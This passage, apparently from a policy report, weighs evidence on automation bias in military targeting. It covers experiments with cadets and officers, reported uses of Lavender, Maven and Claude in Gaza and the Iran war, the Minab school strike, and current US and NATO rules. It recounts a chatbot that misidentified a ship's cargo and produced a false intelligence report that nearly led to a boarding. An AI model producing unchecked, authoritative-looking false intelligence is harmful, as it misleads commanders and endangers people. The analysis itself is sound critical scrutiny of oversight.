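Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little and overestimate how much they know, and more balanced reliance among those who know a lot.

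The rates alone don't support those three labels. About half of the advice was wrong, so changing an answer could be a mistake or an improvement, and the novices labelled averse followed the machine more often than the experts labelled balanced. The evidence for the upper end of the scale also comes from few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, the change improved it about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with a lot.

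Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from an AI or a person | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
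| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could check its advice against the picture. It also adjusts for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap. But the cadets followed wrong AI advice only 20 times in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

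It is also uncertain how much of the difference is due to training. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions in war, so the study had no untrained cadets to compare them with. The cadets were also more often male and more often studying science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. Their own model gives some reason for doubt, because background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. (The model looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.)

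Some of what the study counts as automation bias among the public may have been reasonable. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores should deal with part of this problem, though five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of the public's trials and 44 per cent of the cadets', and conclude that both groups were more inclined to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. These figures are almost certainly too high. Only about half of the advice was right, so 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The count makes sense only if it includes people who had nothing to change because they had already given the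 right answer and agreed with the AI. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of u, and it can't show whether military education reduces aversion.

### Military participants and simulated strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a detailed replica of a targeting decision-support system, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

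Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence. Participants in UNIDIR's 2025 exercises were also worried about over-reliance. His experiment gives good reason to doubt that soldiers always defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they review its advice well, because the reported comparison is between approvals of human and machine information. An officer who approved too many strikes on human intelligence and slightly fewer on the system's advice would still show algorithm aversion, meaning a preference for the human source. To estimate how often participants catch bad advice, the researchers would need to include nominations they knew to be wrong and count how many were refused. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

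An Australian experiment tested decisions that had right answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers film clips of about 20 seconds each. The trainees played a gunner protecting a patrol from a distance, and could click a mouse to fire at an approaching person. The person might carry a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and these labels could be correct or incorrect. The rules of engagement required the trainees to identify hostile intent before firing.

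The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In the sharper version of the first set, the published coefficients imply that the trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person had a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes, but the trainees seem to have paid little attention to it. In the second set they were right about 95 per cent of the time, so the labels could not have helped much.

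Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees preferred to rely on what they could see, and that they distrusted the labels because the briefing warned that some could be wrong. The sample was also small, so a correct label could have changed the share of right decisions by as much as ten percentage points in some clips without the study detecting it. The labels described things already visible on the screen. An analyst who receives a translated phone call or a risk score has nothing comparable to look at, so the result is weak evidence of how analysts would use either.

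Surveys of more senior officers measure attitudes instead. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in AI used in a major war. The survey randomly varied nine features of the technology, including precision, purpose, degree of human control and number of civilian casualties. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems used to collect intelligence, significantly higher than for those used in strikes. Officers also had more trust in systems that kept some human control and came under international regulation.

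*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary, reports that service members question the merits of working with AI in a war against a near-peer adversary. They distinguished between systems in their answers, which is some evidence against blind deference. But the officers in the survey rated each system from a description of its precision and results, without having to use any advice. An officer who says he trusts precise systems more could still fail to notice when one is wrong.

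### Whether explanations help people catch errors

According to the Israeli abstract, explanations reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. Reduced aversion lowers u if the extra approvals are of right nominations, but it also lowers c if some of them are wrong. If explanations halved both rates in the last row of the earlier table, u would fall from 2 to 1 per cent and c from 30 to 15 per cent. Final accuracy would hardly change, falling from 93.2 to 93.1 per cent, but the number of wrong nominations accepted per 1,000 would rise from 49 to about 60. A test that reported only overall accuracy would not reveal the additional mistaken attacks.

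Civilian experiments suggest that explanations can lead people to accept bad advice from an AI. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

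Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). On difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, because following it took less effort than solving the maze. On easy mazes, which people could solve themselves with little effort, the explanation made no such difference. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti similarly found that the most effective designs encourage users to examine the advice and verify it independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

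An explanation that points the analyst assessing the lorry to the intercepted call is therefore useful mainly if someone can translate the recording. Otherwise the analyst can't check the explanation and may only become more confident. A false explanation can also be easy to check, like the one about Christo's trips past the base. Experiments that use correct explanations on tasks with visible answers avoid both problems, so their results probably overstate how much explanations would help in military use.

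Lushenko cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were typical in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the people, as with the opaque system at the start of this section. When the people alone were better, working with AI tended to improve their results. The analysis found no clear sign that explanations or displays of the AI's confidence changed the outcome.

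These results are averages over tasks mostly unrelated to war. They also set a demanding standard, because they compare a person and a machine working together with whichever of the two does better alone. A headquarters that doesn't intend to let software decide alone may only want to know whether its analysts do better with advice than without it. The meta-analysis is still a reason not to assume that a good analyst and a good system will do better together than either would alone, and a force can find out only by testing the combination.

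### Deciding first, stated uncertainty and time pressure

A simple remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways to interrupt quick acceptance in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. In the other two designs, people had to ask for the AI's suggestion or wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

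The aircraft tests already used this remedy, since every participant answered before receiving advice. No group saw the advice first, so the tests did not measure how much the remedy helped, but it may be one reason participants followed wrong advice fairly rarely. Many decision-support systems show the advice first. An analyst who opens a file because the software nominated the person in it has seen the advice before any of the evidence. The headquarters could give a second analyst the same file without the score, but this would require more staff and lose some of the time the software saves.

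*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing a confidence figure for each prediction helped people decide when to trust an AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. To correct an uncertain prediction, people need to know something the AI does not, and the participants' errors tended to overlap with the AI's.

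General statements about a system's quality also influence people. In Kahn and colleagues' test, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-founded trust. Trusting tested systems more is sensible, but the description was uninformative in this experiment because "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. A supplier that exaggerated its tests would sway the cadets just as much. In the larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people with below-average trust in AI also paid little attention to the description, so a test report may fail to reassure the users it is meant for.

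A warning can have the opposite effect. The Australian trainees knew that labels might be wrong and apparently ignored the correct ones too. A force that warns operators that a system makes mistakes, but not where, may raise both c and u. With a warning such as "often confuses cameras with rifles at this distance", operators at least know which labels to check.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed 7 seconds rather than 10, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of the three may have caused the extra switching. Some pictures showed too little of the aircraft to identify it with certainty, so relying more on advice was reasonable in those cases. A test of time pressure alone would show the same pictures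 for different lengths of time and count how often people followed wrong advice.

### Danger, rank and fatigue

None of these participants could kill anyone or come under attack, and it isn't obvious which way real danger would change their behaviour. An officer responsible for an actual death may check more carefully than a cadet completing a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points, but an officer whose troops are under fire may approve any recommendation that seems likely to stop the attack. Lushenko cites research by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, which suggests that danger can affect trust in a technology even when its performance stays the same.

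Rank also matters, but the cadets answered alone, with no commander waiting for an answer or already calling the target valid. In a headquarters, a junior analyst who rejects a target nomination may have to justify the delay to a superior, whereas accepting it needs no justification. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A mistaken approval would then be the fault of the people who wrote the procedures, and tests of individual operators would not reveal the problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, and with sergeants and mid-career officers as well as cadets.

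These studies were all too short for fatigue and habit to develop. The Australian trainees made 12 decisions and the aircraft participants made 10. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that might identify a hundred targets in a year with a system that could generate fifty a day. An analyst using that system would review as many nominations in a morning as a participant reviews in an entire experiment, and would continue for months. Reports from recent wars often describe such habits among operators, and a short test of fresh volunteers is poorly suited to detect them.

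The aircraft test was also unrealistic because about half of the recommendations were wrong, which gave participants many chances to notice that the adviser was unreliable. With a system that errs 4 per cent of the time, an analyst might see 25 nominations before meeting a wrong one. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies to targeting, c would be lower in service than in the experiment, even for the same people. The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software did not flag it. For example, a commander might fail to notice a school because the system left it off the map, and there would be no advice to reject.

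Armed forces could study some of this themselves by adding test nominations to a unit's ordinary work during exercises. The organisers would know which nominations were right and which few were wrong, and would count how many of each the staff accepted. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. To estimate c within about ten percentage points, the organisers would need roughly 100 wrong nominations, which at an error rate of 4 per cent means about 2,500 nominations in total. The staff would be tired by then and under pressure from a waiting commander, but unlike in real operations, they would know that their decisions could not kill anyone.

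## Records from recent wars

Real operations involve fatigue, waiting superiors and deaths, which experiments leave out, but outsiders seldom learn how many target nominations a headquarters reviewed or which were correct. Most public information about AI-DSS in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran comes from officials who praise their systems and from unnamed people who describe failures to journalists. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the reports on Gaza, Ukraine and the American Maven project up to September 2024 and found it hard to tell which technologies the systems contained or what part they played in a particular attack. They treat the reports as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description.

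### Gaza

The Israeli military acknowledges Gospel, a system that mainly nominates buildings as targets. It announced in November 2023 that Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst, and that the aim is for these recommendations to match what a person would identify. In an interview before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the army used to find about 50 targets in Gaza in a year. He said that in 2021 a new machine produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. Neither he nor the announcement gave an error rate or said how long review took.

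Nearly everything publicly known about Lavender, an Israeli military system that nominates people as targets, comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Yuval Abraham published their account in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to the officers, Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and flagged as many as 37,000 people early in the war. After about two weeks, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of those people and judged that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

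If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could shift the 90 per cent figure by only three or four percentage points. The greater uncertainty is about what counted as correct. Hamas also employed police and civil servants, so belonging to it did not by itself make someone a lawful target. The officers said that Lavender's errors included police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who were using a militant's old phone. An error rate of one in ten across the whole list would mean about 3,700 mistakes. But the rate in one sample may not hold for the rest of the list, because the army reportedly changed the threshold from time to time, and a lower threshold would have brought in weaker matches.

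A reviewer can check whether a phone's user is male in twenty seconds. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his brother. At twenty seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military denied the account. It told +972 that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It told the Guardian that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must independently verify every target. In a recorded talk from February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, explained how his team had used known militants to find others in 2021, by ranking people and setting a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions. The talk confirms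 that the method existed, which makes the first denial difficult to accept in full, but it can't confirm the 10 per cent or the 20 seconds, which concern a war that began eight months later. It is also unknown how many people Israel attacked because of a Lavender score, and how many of them an analyst had examined for longer than 20 seconds.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's forces use software mainly to combine and search drone footage. Delta, their best-known system, puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared map, and other programs search the video for vehicles and guns. Palantir, the American company behind Maven, also supplies Ukraine. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there. He was describing his own product, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

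Errors should be easier to discover in Ukraine than in Gaza, because many of the targets there are vehicles that a second drone can film before and after the attack. The Ukrainian military could use this footage to work out how often its software is right, but it has published little that would let anyone else do so.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in a video message that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The main one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Maven now combines data from many sources, marks possible targets and passes them to the staff who prepare strikes.

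Officials discuss Maven on the record, but the evidence on Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, comes mostly from unnamed sources. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several who say that Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the opening attack used Anthropic's tools hours after President Trump declared that the government would drop them. The Pentagon had quarrelled with the company over limits on their use. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI "is not making lethal decisions". His statement and the sources' accounts can both be true, because a person may approve a strike on a target that software found, ranked and described.

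Most of the public figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises an interview in which she said that Maven receives more than 179 data feeds. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also described an army artillery targeter who doubted the system at first but later changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen. He had little information about why the software had flagged them.

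It is unclear whether the targeter was working in Iran, how many of the targets he accepted were genuine, or what happened to them. His clicks may have done little harm if somebody else verified each target, but perhaps nobody did if the people after him assumed that he had checked.

### How long a reviewer has

If n nominations arrive in a day and r reviewers work h hours each, the average time for each nomination is:

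seconds per nomination = (r × h × 3,600) / n

One person reviewing 5,000 nominations continuously for 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each. A hundred people dividing them over a 12-hour shift would have about 14 minutes for each.

| Nominations per day | One continuous reviewer | 100 reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 14 minutes |

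An article in War on the Rocks gives a review time of 86 seconds per strike for the first day of the Iran war, when American forces reportedly made a thousand strikes. That figure would be right only if a single person or panel made every decision in turn. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, so the hundred in the table is an assumption. In practice they would have less than 14 minutes per nomination, since they also have to eat and brief each other, and requiring two people to review each nomination separately would cut the time to 7 minutes.

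Adding analysts does not help an officer who has to approve everything they pass on. If the hundred analysts reject 4,000 of the 5,000 nominations, the officer still receives 1,000 in a 12-hour shift, or one every 43 seconds. A headquarters could then truthfully report that each target had a quarter of an hour of human review, even though the officer legally responsible for the attack had less than a minute to review it.

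The time an analyst needs also depends on the target. In 14 minutes, an analyst can open a recent satellite image of a building but can't watch the building long enough to see who arrives in the morning.

These sums assume that Maven runs at full capacity, and nobody has shown that it did. The system can process 5,000 targets a day, but this is different from the number that staff approve or forces strike. One rocket launcher may produce several nominations if several sensors detect it. Staff reject some nominations and postpone others, and the supply of aircraft and missiles limits how many targets a force can attack. Reported strikes are therefore far fewer. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets attacked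 with the help of intelligence from Claude. At 5,000 a day, Maven could process 3,000 targets in less than 15 hours.

General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before Cooper, said the command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". His figure counts attacks, so it is not the same measure as the 1,000 targets a day that the older version of Maven could process.

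Targets struck on a given day may also have been nominated earlier. Planners prepare many targets before a war, and one hit in the first hour may have had weeks of review. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. If that is right, a substantial share of the 1,000 or more targets probably came from other sources.

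### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Trump first blamed Iran and later said he did not know enough about the strike. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary American investigation had found US forces responsible (TRT World, *'One of the most devastating military errors'*). DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that the administration has still not admitted to the strike.

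Counts of the dead differ. Press reports in March put the death toll at about 175, most of them children, and Iranian state media claimed that at least 168 children were killed. In early April the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's list is the most detailed, and its number of children is close to Bloomberg's, so the claim of 168 children was probably too high. It may have been an early count of everyone killed.

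Most of the public account of the strike's cause comes from a September investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays the investigation's findings in some detail. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls separated it from the military area, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted buildings and a football field. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

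Targeting officials reportedly used satellite images about seven years old in which the school was not visible. Images from about 2019 should have shown the football field that was already visible in 2018, so they may have been older or less clear than the reports suggest, but only the official file could confirm this.

Several checks that might have caught the error were missing. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but that before the attack on Iran they did much of this in minutes with Maven's help. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are, and no one from them reviewed the site. Some Central Command personnel also expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. According to the officials, the internal inquiry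 therefore lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with the flawed intelligence and old images.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who attributed the strike to human error.

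These accounts conflict less than they seem to. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude first proposed the school as a target, and the site had been in the database for years. The officials say that people trusted Maven to catch an old mistake. They could be right even if Palantir never promised such a check, because users often expect more of a system than its contract requires. Müller and colleagues would look to the integrators here, whose job includes making sure users know what a system does not check.

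Militaries also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA later said its staff had located the wrong building on a map and that the databases meant to protect embassies were out of date. The Minab strike might therefore have happened without Maven. But if the staff had still needed hours to prepare the list, somebody might have opened a newer image. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his complaint that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

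After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Software can apparently do some of the checking that staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing. To find the school, the function would have needed access to the analyst's 2019 note or a recent image. An investigator would need to know what Maven showed about the site in February, including the date of the image, and whether anyone opened it.

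A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output that came with it. For Minab, that means asking whether a reasonable staff would have attacked a building based on an old database entry without looking for a recent picture.

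### The ship that American forces nearly boarded

The original source for the incident with the Chinese ship is a CNN report of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that preparations to intercept the ship were well advanced, with armed personnel ready to board and aircraft in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that an analyst at Special Operations Command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

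According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and sent the report out.

The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. A commander who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window has some reason to doubt it, but the same answer in a standard report looks like an analyst's finding. The machine translation in the Airwars story has the same problem. A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have been easy to add and might have led officials to check before any aircraft took off.

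In Homeland Security News Wire's retelling, an AI system misled several analysts, whereas CNN describes one analyst who asked a chatbot a question and passed on the answer. The reported failure was a wrong identification that nobody checked, and no source has suggested that an enemy planted false data.

Even the original report leaves large gaps. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the intelligence was wrong relies on a source who called it "entirely false". It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, responded to CNN's questions. The same source said that the intelligence "almost started a war", which is a guess about what China would have done. There is better support for the claim that false intelligence reached an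 operation in progress and that people then stopped it.

### The armed forces' case

Commanders argue that they need these systems because there is more data than people can search. Kurilla said that in Afghanistan in the late 2000s, the difficulty of gathering and analysing data limited the pace of operations. Cooper said that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems, which Maven has replaced with a single workflow. That could make targeting more accurate as well as faster, since staff can miscopy a coordinate each time they transfer it by hand. Speed can also save lives when the target is a launcher that is about to fire.

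There is good evidence that Maven speeds up targeting. Both its supporters and the officials who described the Minab inquiry say it greatly shortened the work, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first figure comes from exercises and the second from a real war, so the true saving may be smaller, but the comparison would have to be off by a factor of about 100 for the gain to disappear.

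There is much less evidence that the systems make targeting more accurate. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the same corps correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Those figures predate the language models, and Maven may be much better now. They also measure only recognition, and a system that is worse than soldiers at recognising tanks may still help a staff find more of them. Showing that the systems make targeting more accurate would require a comparison of mistaken attacks with and without them, which no armed force has published.

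The War on the Rocks article proposes using the same speed for oversight, with AI that continuously challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Palantir's new function for Maven is a modest step in that direction. Judging such a checker, like judging a human reviewer, requires knowing how many wrong nominations it catches and how many right ones it flags by mistake, and "some anomalies" is too vague to establish either number.

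### Why so little is public

The errors that become public are an unrepresentative sample. Minab became known because many children died in daylight, the missile left identifiable fragments, and parents and journalists could film the ruins. If another missile that day hit an empty warehouse because of an equally old database entry, it may have left no public trace. One known mistake among 1,000 targets would be a rate of 0.1 per cent, and 30 additional unknown mistakes would raise it to about 3 per cent. The public record rules out neither figure. Most successes are also secret, because explaining how software found a hidden launcher would help the enemy hide others.

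Unnamed sources have their own motives for speaking. An officer who objects to a practice may describe its worst days. Officials who take part in an inquiry may prefer a cause that doesn't implicate their own unit, and a supplier wants to keep its contract. Outsiders cannot tell which of these motives applies, and anonymity protects people who take real risks to report wrongdoing, so the possible motives are a reason to seek confirmation but not to dismiss the claims.

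Indian, Singaporean and American outlets were relaying the same Bloomberg investigation when they reported that over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike, so their reports do not independently confirm it. The many reports of the ship incident likewise go back to CNN's four sources. Bloomberg's account is stronger than a single leak because it draws on more than two dozen people and agrees with the earlier New York Times report that the intelligence was out of date. Its claim about AI has less independent support than its claim about the intelligence.

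Congress has had little more success than journalists in getting answers. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that does not write legislation, held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with the calculations of review times, but the hearing did not make the missing Minab report public. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon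 had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, possibly causing faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

The Pentagon's investigation of Minab began in March, and officials say it has been all but complete for months. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reported that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing and that there was nothing new to announce. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

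## What states, armed forces and suppliers have committed to

Most official texts on military AI call for reliable systems and for people who understand them. They differ in whether they are binding and in whether they cover software that advises people or only weapons. The binding law on decision support is still mostly international humanitarian law (IHL), which applies to an attack regardless of what software recommended it. Civilian AI law adds little. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

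### American rules

The most demanding American text, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. Reissued in January 2023, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test them under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Trained operators must be able to easily understand the display and switch functions off.

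The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find and rank targets for an operator, so target-finding software inside a weapon has to meet these requirements. Separate software such as Maven, which passes target nominations to staff who choose the weapon later, probably falls outside the directive, even if it uses the same model for the same task.

The five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover all its AI, including decision support. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its service life. Relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles set no maximum error rate. They also don't require reasons for individual outputs, so staff could comply by learning how Maven works in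 general without finding out why it flagged a particular building.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security with two rules directly relevant to decision support. The first prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless trained staff oversaw the estimate and the system had been rigorously tested. The second required a warning to readers on intelligence reports based solely on AI output. Because of the word "solely", it is unclear whether the second rule would have covered the report about the Chinese ship.

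President Trump revoked the executive order behind this framework in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself cancel the framework, but American policy has since moved away from it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent test office to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous staff. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, he created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to faster adoption. He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

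All of these are instructions from the executive branch to itself. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, but a defence secretary can make those changes without Congress's consent. The principles can also remain in force while fewer people check compliance, and the number of testers probably matters more than the principles to a commander who wants to know whether a system works.

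### NATO and British rules

NATO's members agreed on six principles for the use of AI in 2021. Under these, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and should be tested and assured through NATO or national certification procedures. NATO's revised 2024 strategy added the aim of a shared testing network. The principles became directly relevant to decision support in 2025, when NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command. The principles are political commitments, and no NATO body can order an ally to stop using a system in its own forces.

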